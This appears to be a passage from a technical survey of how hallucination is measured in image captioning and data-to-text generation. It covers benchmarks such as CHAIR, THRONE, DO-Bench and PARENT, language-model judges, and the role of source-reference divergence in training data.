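Li, Du and colleagues found that models' answers about which objects were in an image agreed with their captions. InstructBLIP's answers marked 1,303 objects as absent, and none of these appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4's answers marked 1,445 as absent, and five appeared. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged fewer than nine words, so they had little room for any of the absent objects. This evidence does not show that the two kinds of test agree for long descriptions.

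Kaul and colleagues found that models that gave fewer false answers often invented more objects in their descriptions. Developers who improve a model's POPE score therefore can't assume that its captions have improved too.

### Using language models to read the description

THRONE, a benchmark by Kaul and colleagues, measures hallucination in free descriptions without relying on matching words. The evaluator prompts a vision-language model to describe an image in detail, then gives only the description to separate language models. For each object category, these models classify whether the description implies that such an object is present. Unlike word matching, this method can distinguish objects or people described as present from those mentioned only as imagined, such as hypothetical shoppers.

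Language models make mistakes too, so THRONE uses several of them and several wordings of each question. If the answers do not all agree, it leaves that object out. It compares the remaining decisions with the image labels to calculate precision and recall. Precision gets more weight because the aim is to measure hallucination. When checked against human judgments, THRONE misjudged hallucinations half as often as CHAIR. It still depends on a fixed list of categories and on the accuracy of the labels.

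OpenCHAIR removes the fixed list. As *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) explains, its creators used an image generator to produce pictures from captions that mention a wide variety of objects. A language model extracts the objects from a new caption of such a picture and judges each one. *AdaIAT* (2026), which uses 2,000 of these images, describes three possible verdicts: real, hallucinated or uncertain. The score is

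hallucinated objects ÷ (hallucinated objects + real objects).

Uncertain objects do not affect the score, which is sensible because a caption may not mention everything the image generator drew, and the generator may have left out something the caption mentions. The score covers more kinds of object than CHAIR, but it depends on how well a caption represents a picture and on a language model's judgment.

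*ALOHa* (2024) also uses a language model to extract objects from a caption. It then matches them by similarity in meaning to objects from human captions and an object detector, and a poor match indicates a likely hallucination. This graded score handles near-synonyms better than a fixed list does, but a caption can use a word close in meaning to the correct one and still be wrong, as when it confuses a cat with a dog.

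AMBER combines the two approaches. *MaskCD* (2025) describes it as a benchmark with both free descriptions and yes-or-no questions, which cover attributes and relations as well as the presence of objects. Scoring does not require a language model, which makes the results easier to reproduce because there is no judge model that could change between evaluations.

### Separating poor vision from misleading text

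An overall score does not show why a model gave a wrong answer. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish errors caused by failing to see an object from errors caused by misleading text. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an object unusual for the setting, and then edited each picture to remove an object that would normally belong there. Each scene has ten yes-or-no questions, for a total of 1,240.

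To test vision, they show the model close-ups of the unusual object and ask whether it is present. The PerceptionAbility score is the average share of correct answers across two kinds of close-up. To test the influence of text, they show the whole picture but add increasingly certain statements that contradict it, from "I suspect there is no ..." to "I am certain there is no ...". The PriorRobust score summarizes how often the model still answers correctly as the statements become stronger, both when the object is present and when it has been removed.

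| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29% | 89% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72% | 81% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 93% | 91% |

The newer commercial models resisted misleading statements much better than InstructBLIP-7B, although their PerceptionAbility scores were similar. InstructBLIP-7B's score may overstate its perception, because the close-ups only show objects that are present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will score well even if it identifies objects poorly. InstructBLIP-7B answered "yes" to about 63% of all the questions.

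DO-Bench also tests how models respond to pressure from a false statement by the user. This differs from a language prior, which can lead a model to add a keyboard to a description of a desk when nobody has mentioned one. Most of the pictures are artificial, but Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern when they repeated the test with 50 real photographs.

### Current models and long descriptions

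Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report recent CHAIR results for long descriptions in *HaloProbe*. They gave models 500 MSCOCO images with the request "Please describe this image in detail." The table lists their results beside earlier ones. For the 2026 figures, the models chose the most probable token at each step and used no extra method to reduce hallucination.

| Model | Study | Type of caption | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ |
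|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Baby Talk | Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018 | one sentence | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| LRCN | Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018 | one sentence | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| InstructBLIP | Li, Du and colleagues, 2023 | short caption | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Zohrabi and colleagues, 2026 | detailed description | 51.6% | 15.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | Zohrabi and colleagues, 2026 | detailed description | 31.6% | 8.7% |
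| Qwen3-VL | Zohrabi and colleagues, 2026 | detailed description | 24.8% | 8.0% |

In the 2026 study, the two newer models clearly did better than LLaVA-1.5, an older model still often used for comparison. About a quarter of Qwen3-VL's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with about half of LLaVA-1.5's. With 500 images, chance alone can shift each CHAIRₛ figure by about four percentage points in either direction, far less than this difference.

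Part of the improvement may come from more cautious captions. Zohrabi and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the mentioned objects with coverage of the objects in the picture. It was 74.6% for Qwen3-VL and 75.1% for LLaVA-1.5. Since Qwen3-VL made fewer false mentions but its F1 score was no higher, it probably left out slightly more of the listed objects.

Comparison with the 2018 models is much less reliable. Judged by CHAIRₛ alone, Qwen3-VL seems to hallucinate more than any model in the original study. Its CHAIRᵢ score is near the middle of the 2018 range, with about one invented object in every 12 mentions. CHAIRᵢ gives a fairer comparison because it accounts for the number of objects mentioned, but errors late in long texts still affect it. Longer and more varied descriptions also give CHAIR more chances to misclassify a word. The 2018 models were trained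 on MSCOCO captions, so their vocabulary suited the test unusually well.

Hallucination rates for the same model can differ even between recent studies. For Qwen3-VL, CHAIR marked 20.8% of objects as hallucinated in the study by Chen, Yang and colleagues, but 8.0% in the one by Zohrabi and colleagues. Chen, Yang and colleagues report this rate as the score that random guessing would achieve at detecting hallucinations, which is the same number. One reason for the difference is that they counted only the first mention of each object. Models tend to repeat real objects more often than invented ones, so ignoring repetitions raises the hallucination rate. Across the six models they tested, the rate ranged from 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B to 26.2% for InstructBLIP-7B.

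Length limits also vary. Chen, Yang and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens, while *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) stopped captions at 140. A lower limit can reduce the measured rate simply by cutting off the part of the text where errors are most common. A CHAIR score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the length limit and the rule for counting repeated objects.

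Neither of the two studies with 2026 rates tested the large commercial models. Most of the open models they used had 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Chen, Yang and colleagues warn that the leading systems may hallucinate at different rates. The DO-Bench results for GPT-5.2 and its competitors do not show how often these models invent objects in captions, because the results come from yes-or-no questions.

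A fair comparison with the 2018 study would require current models to caption the same images in about nine words, with the same scoring. The closest evidence is the 2023 result for InstructBLIP, which wrote captions of about that length and had a rate of 3.7%, half the lowest rate in the 2018 study. This suggests that vision-language models can name the main objects in a picture more reliably than the older captioning models. MultiModal-GPT, also in the 2023 study, wrote only slightly longer captions but had a rate of 15.0%, so short captions alone do not explain InstructBLIP's low rate.

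## Measuring invented facts in text generated from data

When text is generated from data, the source is already a list of facts, but a program checking the text must work out which fact a sentence states before it can compare that fact with the data. The simplest methods look up single facts or compare words. The newest give a language model both the data and the text and ask it to mark the errors.

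### Extracting facts and looking them up

Wiseman and colleagues built a fact checker for RotoWire that works in three steps:

1. A program finds the names and values in each sentence. "The Atlanta Hawks defeated the Miami Heat, 103 - 95" contains two teams and two numbers, which gives four possible pairs.
2. A classifier assigns each pair a type of record or marks it as unrelated. It should label (Atlanta Hawks, 103) and (Miami Heat, 95) as points and reject the other two pairs.
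3. The checker looks for each labelled fact in the game's records and counts it as correct if there is a match.

The resulting score is a precision:

precision = extracted facts that match a record ÷ all extracted facts

If a generated report swapped the two scores, both extracted facts would fail the lookup.

The training labels for the classifier came from matching names and numbers in the human reports with the records, so nobody had to label sentences by hand. Some matches were ambiguous. In one game Thabo Sefolosha had five rebounds and five assists, so a "five" in a sentence about him could refer to either statistic. In such cases the training accepted either type. The classifier was over 90% accurate on reports not used in training.

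The table shows results from 2017 on RotoWire's development data, a set of games used to compare models. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the reference text. Both neural systems could copy values directly from the records, and their results here use beam search.

| Reports | Precision | Correct facts per report | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 91.8% | 12.8 | 100 |
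| Template system | 99.4% | 49.7 | 6.9 |
| Best neural system (Conditional Copy) | 71.1% | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Weakest neural system (Joint Copy) | 47.0% | 10.7 | 10.2 |

The template system had by far the highest precision but the lowest BLEU score. Its stock sentences shared few words with the sportswriters' prose, and BLEU hardly measures whether the numbers are right. The human reports score 100 on BLEU only because they are the reference texts. Their precision is below 100%, partly because the classifier makes mistakes and probably also because sportswriters use information from outside the records.

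Wiseman and colleagues also compared the checker's precision scores with people's counts of supported and contradicted facts in single sentences. These counts imply that 42% of the facts in Joint Copy's sentences and 67% of those in Conditional Copy's were supported, close to the checker's 48% and 69% for the same versions of the two systems. For the human-written reports, however, the counts imply only 74%, well below the checker's 92%. The checker therefore seems better at comparing similar systems than at estimating the true share of supported facts.

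### What the lookup misses

The extractor recovers about 60% of the facts that the records support. Suppose a report states ten facts, and the extractor finds six, of which five are correct. The measured precision is 83%, but the share of all ten facts that are correct could be from 50% to 90%, depending on how many of the four missed facts are correct.

A more serious gap is that the checker can't check claims that match no type of record. The template system scored 99.4% even though every report ended with invented fixtures, because the records have no type for future games. The checker similarly misses the phrase "in front of their home crowd" because it doesn't pair a team with a value. The method is therefore good at finding intrinsic hallucinations in numbers but poor at finding extrinsic ones.

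Derived facts, such as a 14-point margin, are also hard to check because no record contains them. The extractor may ignore the claim, or mistake the margin for another statistic and report an error. A checker can handle such claims by turning each one into a small program and running it on the table. For "all five starters scored in double digits", the program would select the starters and test whether each had at least ten points. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) applies this kind of executable verification to inferences that language models draw from tables. If the checker translates a sentence into the wrong program, it can still return a definite but wrong verdict.

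An extractor also has to suit its dataset. Every RotoWire game has the same types of statistic, but in WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, a table about a musician has different fields from one about a politician. The extractor that Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) trained for WikiBio in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* had an F1 score of only 35.1%.

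### PARENT

Dhingra and colleagues therefore proposed a score that doesn't need an extractor. PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) compares the output with the reference text and the table together. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For each n-gram g in the output, PARENT uses two quantities:

- p(g) is the share of its occurrences in the output that the reference matches.
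- w(g) is the estimated probability that the table supports it. In the simplest version, this is the share of its words that appear anywhere in the table, including the field names.

The precision for n-grams of one length is

Σ count(g) × [p(g) + (1 − p(g)) × w(g)] ÷ Σ count(g)

where count(g) is the number of times g occurs in the output. An n-gram gets full credit if it is in the reference, and otherwise it gets as much credit as the table gives it. The overall precision is the geometric mean of the results for lengths one to four.

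The example in the paper is a biography of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The reference says that he played "in the Seattle band Silkworm". The table gives his birthplace as Seattle, Washington, but does not mention the band. Consider the single words in two possible endings for a generated sentence:

- "drummer from Seattle, Washington" has four words. "Drummer" and "Seattle" are in the reference. "Washington" is not, but it is in the table, so it also gets full credit. Only "from" gets none, and the precision is 3/4. A comparison with the reference alone would give 2/4.
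- "drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" has seven words. Four are in the reference, and neither the reference nor the table contains "California", "Grateful" or "Dead". The precision is 4/7.

PARENT also measures recall, meaning how much of the expected content the output includes:

recall = (recall against the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall against the table)^λ

Recall against the reference gives each n-gram the weight w(g). "Silkworm" has a weight of zero, so a system loses nothing by leaving it out. Recall against the table measures how much of each field's value appears in the output, in the right order. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two. By default, it depends more on the table when the reference covers little of it. The final score is

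PARENT = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The table shows the scores for three full sentences, which all begin with Dahlquist's name and dates. ROUGE is another measure of overlap with the reference.

| Ending | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "was a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "was a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

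BLEU prefers the sentence with the invented band. Only PARENT ranks the three in the right order, with the most informative supported sentence first.

To test PARENT more widely, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of sentences about WikiBio tables. They compared systems of different kinds and 13 versions of one neural system. PARENT's average correlation with people's preferences was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the best score based on fact extraction and 0.48 for BLEU. ROUGE's correlation across the 13 versions was −0.59, so a developer who used it to choose among them would tend to pick a worse one.

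These correlations reflect more than faithfulness, because people were also instructed to consider how natural and informative each sentence was. The correlations also apply to whole systems; on pairs of individual sentences, PARENT agreed with people only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PARENT is a reasonable way to compare systems, but not to determine whether a particular biography is safe to publish.

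The simple word matching also misses some false statements. Dahlquist was born in Seattle and died in Skokie, Illinois, but "born in Skokie, Illinois" gets almost full credit for precision because every word except "in" appears in the table. Another weakness has probably grown since 2019. Dhingra and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that a system would produce "Silkworm" without seeing it in the table. A language model trained on Wikipedia may well produce the band's name anyway, and PARENT would credit it because it is in the reference, although the source does not support it.

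### Testing entailment in both directions

A method that considers the meaning of whole sentences can detect the wrong birthplace. Dušek and Kasner checked for omissions and hallucinations with a neural model trained to recognize entailment (*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*). For each pair of texts, the model gives a probability for each of three answers: entailment, contradiction or neutral. A check succeeds if entailment is the most probable answer.

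The model expects ordinary sentences, so a template first turns each fact in the record into one, such as "Blue Spice is a pub." The two directions then work as follows for the sentence that invites readers to bring their children to Blue Spice in the riverside area:

- To find omissions, the model checks whether each fact follows from the generated text. It gives a 97% probability of entailment for the riverside location but only 4% for the pub, which it reports as missing.
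- To find hallucinations, the model checks whether the generated text follows from all the facts together. The probability is 11%, so the text fails.

In the second check, the model gave contradiction the highest probability, 72%. The correct answer was neutral, because the record contains no information about children. The method uses only the fact that the check failed. This is sensible, because the example suggests that the model's answers do not reliably separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations.

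Dušek and Kasner tested the method on restaurant descriptions from E2E and on texts from WebNLG, which pairs small sets of facts from a knowledge graph with descriptions. The table shows how often the method correctly decided whether a text had any error.

| Texts | Standard for comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| E2E, outputs of many systems | a script with rules written for this dataset | 93.3% |
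| E2E, outputs of one neural system | expert annotation | 97.8% |
| E2E, written by people | expert annotation | 70.0% |
| WebNLG, outputs of many systems | ratings by crowdworkers | over 75% |

The first and last figures probably underestimate the method. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and found that the entailment model was right in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. For example, it flagged the phrase "with full service", which the record did not support and the script ignored.

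More worryingly, on human writing the method found only 62.5% of the texts with errors, and only 62.5% of its alarms were correct. People vary their wording much more than the neural systems of 2020 did, and current language models probably do too. Some of the false alarms came from reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price of less than £20. Human judges also need an agreed threshold for vague words like these.

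Larger tables and derived claims are even harder to check. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) had language models write statements about Wikipedia tables and paid people to mark the errors. They then tested TAPAS and TAPEX, two models trained to judge whether a table supports a statement. The models' verdicts correlated only weakly with the human annotations, at 0.12 and 0.11. TAPEX did better on simple statements than on those that required counting or comparison. A language model used as a judge had a moderate correlation of 0.53.

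### Language models as judges

Such a judge receives the data, the generated text and a list of error categories. It returns a list of errors, each with the exact words, a category and a reason. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast of mostly clear skies and strong winds. The data shows rain on Monday and Wednesday, so the judge marks the clear skies as contradictory. It marks the winds as not checkable because the data has no wind speeds. Unlike a single score, this list lets a person check each error against the data.

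*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dusek, 2024) was an early and influential use of the method. To test language models on data they could not have seen in training, Kasner and Dusek built Quintd, a tool that downloads new records from public sources. The data covered weather, ice hockey games, mobile phones, health statistics, and general facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. The models received no examples or special training for the task.

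Human annotators and GPT-4 then marked the errors in the outputs. Both found at least one error of meaning in more than 80% of the texts by the open models Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, which showed that fluent writing was no evidence of accuracy. These were small models of their time, with about seven billion parameters, and the result does not describe current systems.

### How judges compare with people

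A language model and a person can mark similar numbers of errors without marking the same ones. Kasner and colleagues checked for this in 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. They compared the annotations of six language models with those of crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The scores gave partial credit when two marked passages overlapped and had the same category.

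Agreement between the language models and the human annotators was low. DeepSeek-R1, one of the better open models, had an F1 score of 0.23 against the human annotations, on a scale from 0 to 1. But two human annotators did not agree much better with each other, and the strongest models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly matched or exceeded that level of agreement.

The researchers then checked samples of the annotations and judged 49.5% of the models' markings and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' fully correct. The figures are hard to compare directly because half of the models' sample came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. The samples also contained equal numbers from each error category, so rare and difficult categories had more influence than they would in a normal evaluation. Even so, neither group provides a dependable gold standard. Only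 24% of the text in the models' correct markings overlapped with human markings of the same category, which suggests that each group finds errors the other misses.

Many of the models' mistakes were minor, such as choosing the wrong category for a real error or marking a rounded number as misleading. In other cases a model misread the source, for example by claiming that wind measurements were missing when they were in the data. Sometimes a model marked a passage as an error and then explained that the passage agreed with the data.

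The models' main advantage is their low cost. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini. In a preliminary test, removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's F1 score from 0.20 to 0.11. Adding five worked examples improved Llama 3.3's annotations but made DeepSeek-R1's worse. Kasner and colleagues recommend testing a model on an expert-annotated sample before relying on it as a judge. They also suggest letting a model mark possible errors and having people correct them. Both approaches still need a separate check for omissions, because annotators can only mark words that appear in the text.

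Testing a judge on an annotated sample is especially important when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of the texts contain an error, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the correct texts. It will flag 14% of all texts, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged texts will be correct. The same judge would distort the results much less if 80% of the texts had errors. False alarms therefore matter more as generators improve, as labelling errors do in POPE.

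### Error rates of newer generators

The Quintd data also allows a rough comparison between older and newer systems. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) gave the Quintd test inputs to newer language models, again without examples. GPT-5.1 marked the errors in the outputs. The table shows the average number of errors per text.

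| Generator | Wikidata facts | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

The Qwen3 models range from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest made the most errors in every domain, but the largest did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter model on ice hockey and clearly worse on Wikidata facts. Size helped most with weather, where the input is long and a forecast has to summarize many measurements. A larger model is therefore a reasonable first choice for complicated data, but it may not do better on a simple record.

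The averages cannot be compared directly with the 2024 result, which was the share of texts with at least one error, but they set an upper limit on that share. Every text with an error adds at least one to the total, so an average of 0.12 errors per text means that at most 12% of the texts had errors. For GPT-4.1, the limits are 12% for Wikidata facts, 37% for ice hockey, 53% for health statistics and 76% for weather. The average for phones is above one and sets no limit, but even if every phone description had an error, the overall share would be at most 56%.

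In 2024, the shares for the small open models were between 76% and 86%, according to Song and colleagues. GPT-4.1 therefore did clearly better, unless GPT-5.1 missed many errors that the earlier judges would have marked. The comparison is between a large commercial model and small open ones, so it does not measure progress at a fixed size. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well make fewer errors.

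People also annotated 240 of the texts, from four systems. GPT-5.1 ranked the systems much as the annotators did, with a correlation above 0.90. The annotators agreed well on which statements were incorrect, but much less on which were misleading or not checkable. This makes extrinsic hallucinations hard to measure, because they fall under "not checkable." Researchers also cannot test a judge model on this category if people do not agree on what belongs in it.

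Separate counts for these categories are still useful. Song and colleagues trained one small model on texts written by a larger one, and its texts averaged only 0.05 uncheckable claims each but 1.13 incorrect ones. It had almost stopped adding outside information but still often misreported the data. Song and colleagues also had judges measure how much of the data each text covered. This model covered more than others of its size, so shorter or vaguer texts do not explain its low rate of uncheckable claims.

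### Single statements about new tables

Onderková and colleagues had people check 250 statements from each of four open models, so their evidence does not depend on a judge model. The statements covered varied topics and were generated from Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, which were too recent for the models to have memorized. The counts are of passages the annotators marked, and one statement can contain several.

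| Generator | Incorrect or misleading | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 75 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 79 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 | 86 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 95 | 12 |

The one-sentence statements contained 30 to 38 incorrect or misleading passages per 100 statements, a high rate for such short texts. Uncheckable claims were much less common. One model generated the misleading statement that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival. The table listed only the awards for *Bird*, so it could not support a comparison with other films. A checker that only looked up the film and its awards could easily miss this error.

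The models made fewer errors on new data. With the same mix of topics, annotators marked 302 incorrect or misleading passages in 1,000 statements about new tables and 392 in 1,000 statements about older ones. Onderková and colleagues attribute this partly to the models choosing simpler statements for the new tables, such as which group a football team was in. A lower error rate can therefore mean that a system attempted simpler statements. TAPEX, by contrast, gave most models lower scores on the new tables, which is another reason to distrust TAPEX here.

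Evidence for other languages is thinner. The same study generated statements for tables from the German, French and Russian editions of Wikipedia and used Llama 3.3 to judge them. When the models could choose what kind of statement to make, Gemma 3 scored 75.6 out of 100 for English tables, 74.4 for German, 79.6 for French and 83.2 for Russian. DeepSeek-R1 varied more, from 71.5 for English to 56.0 for German, but most differences were smaller than that. The tables also differed between languages, so the differences in scores cannot be attributed to language alone. People checked only the English statements. The similar scores could mean that the models are about as accurate in all four languages, or that Llama 3.3 misses more errors in some of them.

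## Checking whether the training texts go beyond their sources

Training data is one cause of unsupported content. Many reference texts contain information that their sources lack, a mismatch called source-reference divergence. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information as part of the task, so better training on the same pairs will not remove the problem.

### What a well-fitted model learns

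Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, gives the example of a reference text that calls someone "a french writer" when the table lists the profession but not the nationality. Suppose a dataset contains many tables about writers, none of them with a nationality, and 30% of the reference biographies state one anyway. At the word after "is a", the average training loss is

loss = −Σ f(w) × log q(w)

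where f(w) is the share of references that continue with the word w, and q(w) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when q(w) equals f(w) for every word, so a well-fitted model has the probabilities in this table.

| Next word | Share of references | Model's probability | Expected number in 1,000 sampled biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "writer" | 70% | 0.70 | 700 |
| "British" | 12% | 0.12 | 120 |
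| "French" | 9% | 0.09 | 90 |
| "German" | 6% | 0.06 | 60 |
| "Polish" | 3% | 0.03 | 30 |

The model states a nationality in about 300 of 1,000 biographies, as often as the human writers did. Unlike the writers, who knew the nationalities, the model has to guess. If the tables give no other clue and the mix of nationalities stays the same, the probability that a guess is right is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. About 90 of the 300 statements would then be true and 210 false, but the tables would support none of them. Real tables often include a birthplace, so a real model would guess correctly more often.

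Training also penalizes a model for leaving out unsupported details more often than the references do. When 30% of the references state a nationality, the average loss for the choice between stating one and leaving it out (with natural logarithms) is 0.61 if the model states one 30% of the time and 1.39 if it does so only 1% of the time. A larger model or more data of the same kind would only bring the model's rate closer to 30%.

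The result also depends on how the system selects words. If it always picks the most probable one, it can drop rare additions and repeat common ones in every output. Here, it writes "writer" every time and never adds a nationality. But if 60% of the references for some type of table said "British", it would put "British" in every biography of that type.

### Biographies and basketball reports

Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of the reference sentences in WikiBio contain information missing from the table. Three people judged each sentence, and the majority decided. Their agreement was modest (Fleiss' kappa of 0.30) because they sometimes disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer. The figure is therefore approximate, but even if it were much lower, a model would still see many examples of unsupported additions in training.

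In the same study, people preferred the best neural system's sentences to the reference sentences. They had been asked to count any unsupported information against a sentence, even if it was true. A model can apparently add less unsupported information than its training texts do, perhaps because beam search, like picking the most probable word, drops the rarer additions. The ratings don't show this directly, because they also covered style and informativeness.

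Wiseman and colleagues released a second basketball collection alongside RotoWire, with about 10,900 reports by fans from the website SBNation. These reports average 805 words, more than twice the length of RotoWire's, and the researchers describe their language as "often tangential to the statistics themselves". They did not measure how much of the content lacked support, but they chose RotoWire's professional reports as their main test.

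The professional reports also go beyond the statistics. *Map&Make* (2025) notes that they often mention recent form, players' streaks and upcoming fixtures. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) argues that such content leads systems to hallucinate facts, and proposes trimming whatever the box score does not support. The human reports had 91.8% precision in the fact lookup, but this figure understates the problem because the lookup does not check claims about fixtures.

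Checking hundreds of thousands of references by hand is impractical, so Filippova tested two automatic methods on WikiBio. The first calculates the share of words in the reference that do not appear in the table. It gives a poor score to a sentence that calls Ozren Nedoklan a "yugoslav footballer and manager", because the table has no occupation field. But the table lists his clubs and his years as a manager, which support both occupations.

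The second method compares a model that receives the table with one that receives only the preceding words. It flags a word if the first model predicted a different word and the second gave the actual word a higher probability than the first did. In the "french writer" example, the model with the table predicts "writer", while the model without it gives some probability to a nationality. The method flags nothing in the Nedoklan sentence, so it allows the inferred occupations but also "yugoslav", which is not in the table.

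Discarding the worst references did not work well. Filippova trained a model on the 20% of WikiBio with the best word overlap and scored it with PARENT. Precision rose only from 75.9 to 76.3, while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. The smaller dataset may have been part of the problem, and word overlap penalizes good sentences that paraphrase the table. Other training methods keep all the data and give the model a noise level for each example.

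### Cleaning the restaurant data

References can diverge from the source even when people write them directly from it. For the E2E dataset, crowdworkers described restaurant records, and up to 40% of the data omits or adds information. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) tested the effect of training systems on a cleaner version.

They kept the human texts and corrected the records. A script searched each text for expressions of the eight E2E attributes, such as area or price range, and built a new record from what it found. For example, one text placed a coffee shop called Cotto in the city centre, but its record listed the riverside. The corrected record lists the city centre, so it supports the text. In a manual check of 200 corrected examples, 39 still had an error.

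Dušek and colleagues then trained two neural systems, TGen and SC-LSTM, on the original and cleaned data. They measured the slot error rate:

slot error rate = (added facts + missing facts + wrong values) ÷ facts in the record

TGen can use a reranker, which chooses the candidate text that seems to match the record best. The table shows results on the original test data.

| System | Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | Total |
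|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen, no reranker | original | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% |
| TGen, no reranker | cleaned | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.21% | 0.97% |
| TGen, with reranker | original | 0.14% | 4.11% | 0.03% | 4.27% |
| TGen, with reranker | cleaned | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| SC-LSTM | original | 2.79% | 18.90% | 9.79% | 31.51% |
| SC-LSTM | cleaned | 3.85% | 17.39% | 8.12% | 29.37% |

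Cleaning the training data cut TGen's errors by 94% without the reranker and by 97% with it. TGen trained on cleaned data without the reranker made fewer errors than TGen trained on the original data with it. SC-LSTM improved only slightly, so the benefit depends on the system.

Nearly all of TGen's improvement came from fewer omissions. It rarely added facts before the cleaning, and without the reranker it added slightly more afterwards. The script cannot detect additions outside the eight attributes, but a manual check of 100 outputs from each of four versions of TGen with the reranker found no added facts. Without the reranker, the error rate fell only to 13.09% when Dušek and colleagues corrected just the additions in the training data, but to 2.61% when they corrected just the omissions.

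The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can learn mismatches from its training texts, but weak evidence about hallucination. Part of the gain may also come from more varied training data, since the number of distinct training records rose from 4,862 to 8,362. Dušek and colleagues consider the data's greater accuracy the more likely reason, because training on cleaned data also helped on the more varied cleaned test set.

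### Errors that remain when the references are clean

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests the explanation with references that people edited to match their tables. The references began as Wikipedia sentences that seemed to describe a table on the same or a linked page. Annotators highlighted the cells that supported each sentence and deleted every phrase without support. They then replaced unclear pronouns with names and corrected the grammar.

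One original sentence says that a sprinter won a German under-23 title and was then selected for two events at the 1995 World Championships. The table lists the championships but not the German title or the selection. The final version is "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." The deletion step changed 85% of the sentences and reduced their average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens, so the original sentences evidently contained a lot of material that their tables did not support.

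Parikh and colleagues then had people judge outputs from two models trained on the edited sentences. They counted an output as faithful only if the table or one of the references supported everything in it. 93.6% of the human references were faithful, compared with 76.2% and 73.6% of the models' outputs. If the models had only reproduced the references' rate of additions, about 6% of their outputs would have been unfaithful instead of about a quarter, so most of these errors need another explanation.

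The models sometimes added plausible words such as "first" and "winning". In one example, according to the reference, Western Province lost 17–6 to Transvaal in the 1939 Currie Cup, a rugby competition. A model added the claim that "the first currie cup was played in 1939" and reversed the result by writing that Western Province won.

Some divergence may remain even in ToTTo, because the annotators saw the whole table while these models received only the highlighted cells, their headers and some titles. Another reference states that a motorcycle season had six races, which a reader can find by counting the table's rows. The model did not receive all the rows and wrote "eight". Developers can thus recreate divergence by shortening the input after the annotators have finished. Giving the model the full table lowered the PARENT score from 52.6 to 30.7, so it is not a simple remedy.

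### Earlier scans in radiology reports

Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier scans, but a model may receive only the current image. A radiologist who has seen the earlier scans can justifiably write "heart size is unchanged", but the phrase is an extrinsic hallucination when the model's only source is the current image, which can't show whether the size has changed.

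Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports, for 18 keywords such as "unchanged" and "prior". They found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. The figure somewhat overstates the problem because "change" can also describe a current finding, as in "degenerative changes".

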